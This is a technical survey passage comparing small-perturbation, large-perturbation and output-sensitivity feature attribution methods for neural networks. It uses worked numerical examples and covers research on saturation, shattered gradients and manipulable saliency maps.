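# Perturbation-based feature attribution for neural networks: small-perturbation, large-perturbation and output-sensitivity methods compared

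## Input change, output change and the three families

A feature attribution describes which parts of an input mattered to one output of a neural network. It usually gives each part a score, but sometimes it is a short list of parts. The parts, called features, can be pixels in a photograph, tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, or columns in a table of patient records. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing the scores, and two of them applied to the same prediction often rank the features differently.

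Much of that disagreement comes from what each method assumes about the change made to the input and the change measured in the output. Small-perturbation methods change the input slightly and measure the rate at which the output changes in response. Large-perturbation methods replace features entirely and measure how much the output changes. Output-sensitivity methods limit how much the output can change and search for the broadest input changes that stay within that limit.

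Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention using attributions to choose which features a model should use, to debug it, and to improve users' trust in it. One model that needs debugging is a classifier described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), which recognises cars partly by the highway behind them. Its accuracy on familiar photographs will not expose the fault, since cars and highways mostly appear together, but an attribution that gives the asphalt high scores might.

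### The output function, its gradient and a missing feature

A trained network computes a function from input numbers to output numbers. VGG16, an image classifier common in attribution experiments, takes 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) and returns 1,000 probabilities, one per category. An attribution explains a single number, so the user picks one output, usually the one for the category the network predicts. f(x) denotes that number, where x is the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes f to be the category's raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Other work explains the probability, which is slightly different because it also falls when a rival category's score rises.

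To perturb an input is to change it on purpose and observe what happens to f. The change can be as slight as one shade of red in one pixel. Mucsányi and colleagues work through that case. A pixel in a cat photograph has a red value of 232. Raise it to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. The output has then responded at a rate of −0.1 percentage points per step of red. The gradient of f is the list of such rates, one for each feature, with the step δ shrunk towards zero:

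rate for feature i ≈ [f(x with feature i raised by δ) − f(x)] / δ

Changing a red value by one step only roughly approximates a change that shrinks towards zero, though it is the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image allows. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes all the rates of change in one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas changing the features one by one would take 150,529 runs for VGG16.

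A large change that removes a feature requires a replacement value, a difficulty that a tiny change avoids. Most models need a value for every feature, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), so an experimenter cannot simply withhold a pixel. The replacement, called the baseline, can be black, grey, an average over the training data, or a patch painted in from the surroundings. The choice of baseline affects what the result means. Mucsányi and colleagues note that if the experimenter pastes part of a dog into a cat photograph, the test shows which features favour "cat" over "dog" rather than the effect of a missing patch.

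Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline can change the attribution even when the function and input stay the same. Let f be the product of two features, both equal to 1, so that the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients and another standard method then split the credit evenly. With a baseline of (1, 0), the baseline differs from the input only in the second feature, and Integrated Gradients gives that feature all the credit.

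### What each family fixes and what it measures

A small-perturbation method measures the rate at which the output changes for an infinitely small change in the input. The gradient is the standard example. It needs no baseline and has an exact mathematical meaning, but it describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. Where the function is flat (saturation), the gradient can be close to zero for a feature whose removal would change the output substantially.

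A large-perturbation method fixes the input change by replacing features outright, then measures the difference in output. The simplest version sets one feature to its baseline and records f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a baseline of zero and call this method Occlusion-1. The result depends on how many features are replaced at once. When they covered parts of an image with grey squares of various sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the bigger squares. When features interact, it is also unclear how much of the difference to attribute to each one. Several rules exist for dividing the total, and the best known is the Shapley value from game theory.

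An output-sensitivity method fixes a tolerance, meaning the largest change in output that counts as no change, and then searches for the largest or broadest input change that stays within it. *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation* (Hara, Ikeno and colleagues, 2018) allows each feature i to decrease by up to uᵢ and increase by up to vᵢ, so that the ranges form a box around the input. The method maximises the sum of all the uᵢ + vᵢ, on condition that no point inside the box changes the predicted category. The narrower a feature's range, the more important the feature is, because it has less room to vary before the predicted category may change.

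The tolerance takes different forms in different work. Hara and colleagues express it through the category, so the scores may drift as long as the winner stays the winner. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, set a numerical limit ε. They keep some features, fill in the rest at random, and look for the smallest kept set S with

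average of ½ · (f(x) − f(x with the features outside S randomised))² ≤ ε

This limit applies to an average, so an occasional random filling can still change the output a lot. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) blurs an image everywhere except in one region and searches for the smallest region that keeps the category's score at or above a chosen level. All three searches let as much of the input change as the limit on the output permits, but only Hara and colleagues give each feature its own range. The other two divide features into those to keep and those that may change, or place them on a scale between the two.

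The search can also be reversed to find the smallest input change that alters the output. This version is older and better known because it also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. Hara and colleagues derived their definition by reversing the adversarial search. The corresponding notion in philosophy is the counterfactual explanation. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021) treats adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations as the same thing, which leaves open why adversarial changes are invisible to people and don't fall on the objects in the picture.

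Both forms are in current use. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a query language for explaining classifiers, with one query for the "minimum change required" and another for the "maximum change allowed". In one of its examples, a model classifies the input (0, 1, 1, 1) as negative, and the maximum change allowed leads to (0, 0, 0, 0), so three of the four features can flip together without changing the answer. The smallest flip that reverses the decision would not have revealed this. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes sets of features that preserve a prediction from sets that modify it.

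### Two senses of "perturbation-based"

Much of the literature uses "perturbation-based" more narrowly, for methods that remove or mask features and run the network again. Ancona and colleagues use the term this way and put gradients under "backpropagation-based". Fong and colleagues divide the field similarly, and Sarpong and Commey keep separate gradient and perturbation families. Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as measuring influence "without requiring perturbations".

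Earlier work also uses "perturbation" in the wider sense. Covert and colleagues observe that some methods calculate gradients to examine infinitesimal perturbations. Mucsányi and colleagues place gradients and removal at opposite ends of a spectrum of perturbations. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) treats every attribution technique as a perturbation of either the input or the network's internal state.

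The narrower sense sorts methods by how they are computed, which is useful to anyone with limited computing time. Removal needs at least one run of the network per feature, and Ancona and colleagues cite a method that takes up to hours for a single image. But how a score is computed is a poor guide to what it means. To find the widest box, Hara and colleagues replace f with a linear approximation built from its gradient and cap every movement at a small value. Their method is computed like a gradient method, yet its scores are widths, not rates. Scores from removal methods can also differ in meaning. The 26 methods that Covert and colleagues unify under feature removal include some that score each feature by the resulting change and others, such as the method of Fong and colleagues, that search for a region able to keep the output high. In the wider sense, each method is defined by an input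 change and an output change, which a reader can compare directly.

The labels "small" and "large" also avoid the ambiguity of "local" and "global", which Ancona and colleagues and Mucsányi and colleagues use. Elsewhere in the field, and in other parts of Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook, a global explanation is one that covers a whole model rather than a single prediction.

### One linear function, different rankings

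The families can give different attributions even for a function with only two features. Let f = 3a + b, with a = 1, b = 6 and a baseline of zero for both features. The output is 9.

The gradient is (3, 1). A small increase in a moves the output three times as fast as the same increase in b, so a ranks first.

We now replace each feature with zero in turn. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 9 to 6, so a contributes 3. Setting b to zero lowers it from 9 to 3, so b contributes 6. The contributions add up to the full output of 9, and b ranks first.

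With a tolerance of 4, the output-sensitivity family looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the output within 4 of its original value when the others are set to zero. Keeping only b gives 6, an error of 3, which is within the tolerance, while keeping only a gives 3, an error of 6. The method therefore selects b and leaves out a, even though a supplied a third of the output. The mirror form also picks b, since removing b shifts the output by more than 4 and removing a does not. The two results have to fit together this way. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the general rule that a set of features can flip a prediction exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient to keep that prediction.

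The function is linear, and every method has computed its result correctly. Someone who can add one unit to either feature should choose a, even though more of the 9 came from b. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second should put the next dollar into the second, even though the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

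In a linear model, the rate is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by a feature's distance from the baseline gives the removal effect exactly (3 × 1 and 1 × 6 in the example). The rankings can still differ, because a ranking by rate ignores the distance. Ancona and colleagues write that the two kinds of attribution converge when the model is linear, and Mucsányi and colleagues write that the distinction between them disappears. These claims hold only in the sense that one set of scores can be converted into the other.

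Each answer also depends on a choice that the scores don't show. The gradient depends on the unit of measurement. If a is recorded in tenths, its value becomes 10 and its coefficient 0.3, so the gradient becomes (0.3, 1) and b ranks first. The contributions stay at 3 and 6, but they depend on the baseline. If the natural "absent" value of b were 5 instead of zero, b would contribute 1 and a would rank first. The search for a set to keep depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 2 both features have to stay, at 6 either one alone is enough, and at 9 the search can discard both.

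The ranking depends on which input changes are allowed as well as on the tolerance. Suppose the features can move freely around their present values instead of dropping to zero, and the tolerance is still 4. Moving a by one unit uses three units of tolerance, while moving b by one unit uses one, so the widest-box search lets b range from 2 to 10 and keeps a fixed. Because a now has the narrower range, it ranks first, as it did under the gradient.

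The table sets out the assumptions and the question for each family.

| Family | Input change assumed | Output change assumed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-perturbation | Tiny, around the actual input | Any size, read as a rate | How fast does the output respond if this feature moves slightly? |
| Large-perturbation | Outright replacement by a baseline | Any size, read as a difference and assigned to features | How much of the output depends on this feature having its actual value and not the baseline? |
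| Output-sensitivity | The largest or broadest that a search can find among the permitted changes | None beyond the tolerance | Which features have to stay as they are, or nearly so, for the output to hold? |

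## Small perturbations: the gradient as a measure of importance

Researchers were using gradients to explain single predictions before deep networks became standard in image classification. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) worked with older classifiers such as Gaussian processes and support vector machines. They explained a prediction by the gradient of p(x) at the input x, where p(x) is the classifier's probability that x belongs to the positive class. A positive entry in the gradient means that this probability rises as the corresponding feature increases.

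Their main application was drug discovery. They trained a model to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then looked at the gradient entries for chemical groups that toxicologists consider dangerous, such as the epoxide. The epoxide entry was positive for almost all compounds containing that group, except the steroids, for which it was just below zero. Toxicologists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983, but the researchers had not given the model this information. An importance score averaged over all compounds would have hidden the exception.

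Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a category is w·I + b for an image I. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network's score S is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ it has a linear approximation:

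S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Each pixel of a colour image has three weights in this approximation, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value to make a saliency map. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change affects the score most, and the researchers expected them to lie on the object.

They used this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their network had learned from category labels alone, with no data on object locations. They took the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map as samples of the object's colours, ran a segmentation algorithm to find the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. So the gradient carries information about where an object is, although some of the accuracy came from the segmentation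 step.

### How one backward pass yields every score

A network small enough to work through by hand shows where the scores come from. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units. Each unit is a rectifier (ReLU), which passes on its sum if the sum is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − 3b)
f = h₁ + 4h₂

At a = b = 1, the first unit outputs 3. The second has a sum of −2 and outputs 0, so f = 3.

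The backward pass starts from the output f, which changes by 1 for each unit change in h₁ and by 4 for each unit change in h₂. But h₂ is off, so small changes in a and b affect the output only through h₁. Multiplying the rates along that path gives 1 × 2 = 2 for a and 1 × 1 = 1 for b, so the gradient is (2, 1).

In a large network, the pass repeats this layer by layer. It computes the rate for each hidden unit once and reuses it for everything below that unit, so a single pass is enough for any number of features. This reuse also makes attribution patching practical, a technique for scoring activations inside language models.

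A gradient may not predict the effect of a larger change, because it describes the network with its present pattern of active units, and a larger change can produce a different pattern. In the example, if b drops to zero, the second unit's sum becomes 1 and the unit switches on, so f = 2 + 4 = 6. The output doubles, although the gradient of +1 suggests that lowering b should reduce it.

### Plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

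Users of the plain gradient have to decide whether to keep its sign. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value saliency maps out of their comparison because such maps do not separate evidence for a category from evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the better choice depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the MNIST collection are always white, so a positive gradient consistently favours the digit. In ordinary photographs, the sign for an object such as a ball depends on whether it is lighter or darker than its background, and absolute values gave clearer maps.

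Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

score for feature i = xᵢ × (rate for feature i)

For a linear function, this is exactly what the feature contributes relative to a baseline of zero. For any other function, it is an extrapolation that treats the slope at the input as constant all the way to zero. In the small network above, the scores are 2 for a and 1 for b, which add up to the full output of 3. But removing b raises the output from 3 to 6, so b contributes 3 − 6 = −3 and its score has the wrong sign.

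Ancona and colleagues report that multiplying the gradient by the input was proposed to sharpen attribution maps. Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. If black is stored as zero, black pixels always score zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it.

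SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of n gradients, each taken at x + fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

They recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested taking the mean gradient in a small box around the input, to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data. SmoothGrad still measures a rate of change, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. (It also coincides with a form of LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the input.)

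Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, with the largest improvement for objects on a uniform background. A more coherent map is easier to read, but it does not necessarily describe the network better. They presented their explanation of why averaging works as a conjecture.

Anyone who reads these scores as importance assumes that the function is close to linear at the scale that matters, that tiny changes to the input are meaningful, and that the features share a unit of measurement.

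### Features with different units

The mathematics assumes a shared unit. Baehrens and colleagues note that the gradient, scaled to length one, is the direction in which a small step of fixed length changes the prediction most. Measuring the length of a step requires adding up changes in different features. This is straightforward for pixels, which all have the same range, but for a table with columns for age and income, someone has to decide how many dollars of income to treat as equal to one year of age.

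The usual solution is to standardise the features. When Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier of iris flowers, they first rescaled each of the four measurements using its mean and variance, so that a unit step meant one standard deviation. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the ranking of features depend on which flowers were in the sample.

Gradient times input does not depend on the size of the input's unit, because a smaller unit raises the value and lowers the slope by the same factor, but it does depend on where the scale has its zero. For example, 20°C is 293 kelvin, so the score for that temperature is almost 15 times as large in kelvin, although the slope per degree is the same on both scales.

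### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. At x = 1, the slope is 5·exp(−5) ≈ 0.034, but setting x to zero reduces the output from 0.993 to 0. The gradient therefore gives the function's only feature a score close to zero. Gradient times input gives the same score, because x = 1.

Classifiers often have this shape, because a category's score can stop rising once there is enough evidence for it. Baehrens and colleagues describe a case with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class, the outer two belong to another, and only the horizontal position matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and does not explain the prediction.

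They suggest using the second derivatives there, which measure how the slope changes. In the three-cluster case, these show that the horizontal direction is the important one, but not whether left or right matters more. This method only works if the function has some curvature at the input. In the exponential example, using the first and second derivatives together gives an estimated drop in output of 0.118 when x is removed, still far from the actual drop of 0.993. Baehrens and colleagues concede that in flat regions, derivatives at the input give no meaningful explanation.

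Averaging does not help much either. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, a fifth of the distance from the input to zero, the average slope at x = 1 rises only from 0.034 to 0.056, because the noisy inputs rarely reach the steep part of the curve. Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by averaging the slope along the whole path from a baseline to the input, but unlike the plain gradient, it requires a baseline.

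### Ripples and shattered gradients

A function can also be almost straight and still have a misleading slope. Let f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so on an ordinary graph the function looks like a straight line with slope 1. Its actual slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Two inputs about 0.003 apart can receive scores of opposite sign.

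At x = 0 the slope is 11. If x were a pixel value between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image would be 1/255, or about 0.004. With a slope of 11, this step should raise the output by 0.043, but the output falls by 0.003 because the step covers more than half a ripple. The gradient is accurate for much smaller steps, but an 8-bit image cannot represent them.

Gaussian averaging works well on this function. The average slope at x = 0 for noise of standard deviation σ is

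1 + 10·exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

Without noise, the slope is 11. It falls to 7.07 at σ = 0.001 and to almost exactly 1 at σ = 0.005, when the noise covers most of a ripple. These figures assume infinitely many samples. Individual slopes vary so much that the average of 50 has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope it is meant to estimate. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

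Smilkov and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a trained image classifier. They gradually moved an image towards a noisy copy that people could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel fluctuated substantially, even compared with the largest entry in the gradient.

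Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) propose a mechanism in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. The gradient of a rectifier network is a sum over active paths, which are chains of active units. They assume that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both of two inputs. Half of the units active for one input are then inactive for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which is below one in a thousand for ten layers. When they plotted the gradient of a 24-layer network along a line of inputs, it looked like white noise.

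The correlation falls much more slowly, as about 1/√L, in residual networks with suitable normalisation. Each layer in a residual network adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. For a 100-layer network of this kind, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's addition is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 without this scaling.

Their analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. They were trying to explain why deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps are noisy. The result shows that depth alone does not produce smooth gradients, but how rough the gradients remain after training has to be measured.

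### Logits, probabilities and the softmax argument

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the category's raw score, called a logit, and much later work does the same. A classifier converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same function g(x) to every logit in this formula leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)). The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

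Suppose a classifier computes a cat logit of 2a and a dog logit of b, and ignores a third feature c. The gradient of the cat logit with respect to (a, b, c) is (2, 0, 0). Adding 100c to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but the gradient of the cat logit becomes (2, 0, 100), so c appears fifty times as important as a. The original gradient is also incomplete, because its b component is zero even though raising b makes "cat" less probable.

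*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to a VGG19 image classifier, altering its logits without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits highlighted the upper left corner, whatever category the network assigned to the image. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Ordinary networks have not been altered in this way, and their logit gradients usually do highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why, given that training rewards only correct probabilities and leaves g free. They hypothesise that the logits also come to reflect how typical an image is of its category. For an image of a cat, the logit gradient would then point towards a more typical cat, so it would tend to look like a cat whether or not the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels.

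Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on networks trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories. One network had an extra training penalty that brought its logits closer to the distribution of real images, another had a penalty with the opposite effect, a third had a penalty on large gradients, and a fourth was standard. They replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. The gradients of the first and third networks were best at identifying dispensable pixels, and those of the second were worst. They then used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the standard network, and those from the first and third networks worked better than its own. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good-looking map describes the particular network it came from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

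Differentiating the probabilities instead avoids this problem, because the added function cannot affect them, but it increases saturation. With two categories, the derivative of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. This factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their order, but it makes all the scores tiny. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the gradient of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, is also close to zero for confident predictions, so random effects of training can swamp it. They also show that adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss can change its gradient drastically while hardly changing its value, as in the ripple example.

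*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods located the relevant pixels better when they explained logits rather than probabilities, although their results varied considerably between the two choices. The softmax argument shows what a logit gradient could contain, but not how much of it is present in a normally trained network. A user who can name a rival category can avoid the dilemma by explaining the difference between the two logits, because the added function cancels and no softmax flattens the result. For the cat and dog classifier, the gradient of this difference is (2, −1, 0), with or without the added 100c.

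### Sensitivity to features that are absent

Suppose a network measures the evidence for a digit in the top half of an image, t, and in the bottom half, b, and outputs the sum f = t + b. In one image the digit is at the bottom, so t = 0 and b = 1. The gradient with respect to (t, b) is (1, 1). It gives the empty top half as much importance as the half with the digit, because a small increase in t would raise the output as much as the same increase in b.

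*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested gradients on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has one block with a digit and one with an uninformative pattern, so the location of the useful features is known. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks, because other images in the dataset had a digit where the pattern was. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for networks with one very wide hidden layer.

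The paper also tests gradients on four image datasets with a procedure called DiffROAR. DiffROAR uses the gradient to rank the pixels of every image, then trains new networks on images that keep only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If the ranking is good, the networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate. Gradients from normally trained networks could fail this test badly, while those from networks trained to resist adversarial examples passed it. Retraining measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. BlockMNIST therefore provides more direct evidence, though its images are much simpler than photographs.

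Whether leakage is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A gradient measures only how the output would respond to a change in the input, and the output would respond to a change in the empty block. It is an error to read the map as a list of the evidence in this image.

Adversarial training also makes the maps look better. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this is a general property of networks that resist small adversarial changes, not a side effect of one training procedure. Developers who can still retrain a model may benefit from this, but it does not help explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different network.

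### Changing the map while keeping the prediction

If gradients fluctuate over short distances, one can search for a nearby image with a different map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such images starting from 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly. They limited how much each pixel could change, required the predicted label to stay the same, and examined plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT.

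The researchers first added random noise, moving every pixel value up or down by 8. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This is still well above the roughly 2% expected by chance in an image of about 50,000 pixels. The noise mainly reshuffled scores locally, and the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps far more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a truck. Integrated Gradients was also vulnerable, though it was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

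Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect to second derivatives and to the number of inputs. A small change δ to the image alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a simple one-layer model, the largest possible relative change grows with the number of pixels, because many tiny changes can add up. The maps were more stable on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, which fits this account.

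Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map freely. They took two images, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. The search minimised

‖new map − target map‖² + γ·‖new output − old output‖²

where γ sets how strongly to penalise a change in the output. They ran it on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, with the classifier VGG-16. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the vector of outputs was around 0.001. In one demonstration, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat, and in another the map spelled out a sentence announcing that it had been manipulated. Three other architectures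 gave comparable results.

They explain this by the geometry of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can change the gradient's direction considerably while leaving the output unchanged. In rectifier networks, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so a short move can cross a kink and change the gradient abruptly.

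### What a robustness test should hold fixed

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the results differ because the network responds differently at the two points. On this view, the fault lies with the network, or with a reader who assumes that a map of one image also describes all similar-looking images. This defence is sound given the definition, but it offers little to the doctor in their example, who may use the map to choose a biopsy site and cannot tell whether the map for an almost identical scan would have indicated a different one.

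Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Rethinking Robustness*. Inputs that look alike may not be similar to the network, and a good attribution method should give different explanations for different outputs. Yet in many tests, a difference between the attribution maps of two similar-looking inputs counts against the method. In one of the paper's examples, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image led the network to misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%.

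They therefore count an input x̃ as similar to x only if the distance between them is at most ρ and their logits for the predicted category differ by at most δ. Their robustness score is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such inputs. They train a separate image generator for each x to find these inputs.

The objection applies to tests that add noise without checking the output. It is weaker against the manipulation experiments, because Ghorbani and colleagues preserved the label and found no significant change in confidence, and Dombrowski and colleagues built a comparison of outputs into their search. The new test also has weaknesses. Kiourti and colleagues set δ high in their experiments, so the condition on the output requires little more than the same predicted category. They also compare logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit could change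 which inputs count as similar without changing any probability.

### Smoothing the gradient

If sharp bends cause the instability, smoothing them should reduce it. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each rectifier with a softplus unit, which has a similar shape but no kink. A parameter β sets how sharply the softplus bends, and it approaches the rectifier as β grows. For such networks, they prove that the gradient, scaled to length one, can change by at most β·C·d between two nearby inputs with the same output. Here d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of inputs that share that output, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore lowers the limit on how much the map can change. In their experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful.

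SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version. In deeper networks, the two methods only produce similar-looking maps. Softplus needs a single forward and backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

Both kinds of smoothing involve a compromise. The softplus map is the gradient of a modified network, while the prediction still comes from the original. SmoothGrad uses the original network but evaluates it on noisy images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some of the noise pushes pixels outside their valid range, and that almost every SmoothGrad map contains a resulting error, at a proportion of up to 12.62%. The noise can also change the prediction. In Kiourti and colleagues' example, Gaussian noise with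 a standard deviation of 0.04 left only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly classified. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less noise than Smilkov and colleagues recommend. For a network this fragile, SmoothGrad would mostly average the gradients of images that the network misclassifies.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose a repair called Semantic Pullbacks that avoids noisy images. In the backward pass of a rectifier network, each unit acts as a gate, with a value of 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Semantic Pullbacks replace this 1 or 0 with the probability that the unit would be on if its summed input varied randomly around its current value. The forward pass, and so the prediction, stays the same.

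In the two-unit network from earlier, the sums were 3 and −2. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2, the gates become 0.93 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0. The score for a is then 0.93 × 2 + 0.16 × 4 = 2.5, and the score for b is 0.93 × 1 − 0.16 × 12 = −1.0. The plain gradient gave b a score of +1, although removing b raises the output. The softened version corrects the sign because it includes some of the influence of the unit that is off. With a standard deviation of 1, however, the softening is too weak to correct the sign, and the score for b is 0.73.

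The method also changes how the gradient is computed in layers such as attention, the component of language models and many newer image models that determines which parts of the input to combine. The full gradient includes terms for how the combination itself would change. Satkiewicz and colleagues omit these terms and treat the combination as fixed. For networks with attention, a single pass often highlighted the background, so they also take a step in the direction of the first result and compute the scores again from there.

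Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the method with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and several others on 1,000 photographs, using two convolutional networks and one with attention. On the convolutional network ResNet50, it reduced a measure called infidelity by several orders of magnitude relative to gradients, and its maps changed little under small changes to the input. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change. They chose it partly because it involves large perturbations, which a plain gradient is not meant to describe. The improvement is therefore evidence that softened gates describe the network better over larger distances, not that they measure its slope at the input more accurately.

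## Large perturbations: removing a feature and choosing what replaces it

Large-perturbation methods remove a feature and measure how the output changes, whereas small-perturbation methods can only predict that change from a slope. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the simplest large-perturbation method, occlusion, to test whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings.

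The occlusion method covers part of a photograph with a grey square, runs the classifier and records the probability of the correct category. This is repeated with the square at different positions across the image. The score for each position is the drop in probability from the intact image, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a 35-pixel square that moves 7 pixels at a time has 28 × 28 positions, so the full map takes 785 runs of the network, including one for the intact image.

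In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face with the square sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top category. In a photograph of a car, covering the wheel affected the output most, even though the strongest response in the last convolutional layer came from lettering on the bodywork.

The same procedure works for single words in a text or single columns in a table, where it usually goes by the name leave-one-out. Saturation is less of an obstacle here than for gradients, because the replacement can take the input out of the flat region. Redundancy is still a problem. If a review contains two words and either is enough to make it positive, replacing one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. (Methods that use the Shapley value also remove features in groups, partly for this reason.)

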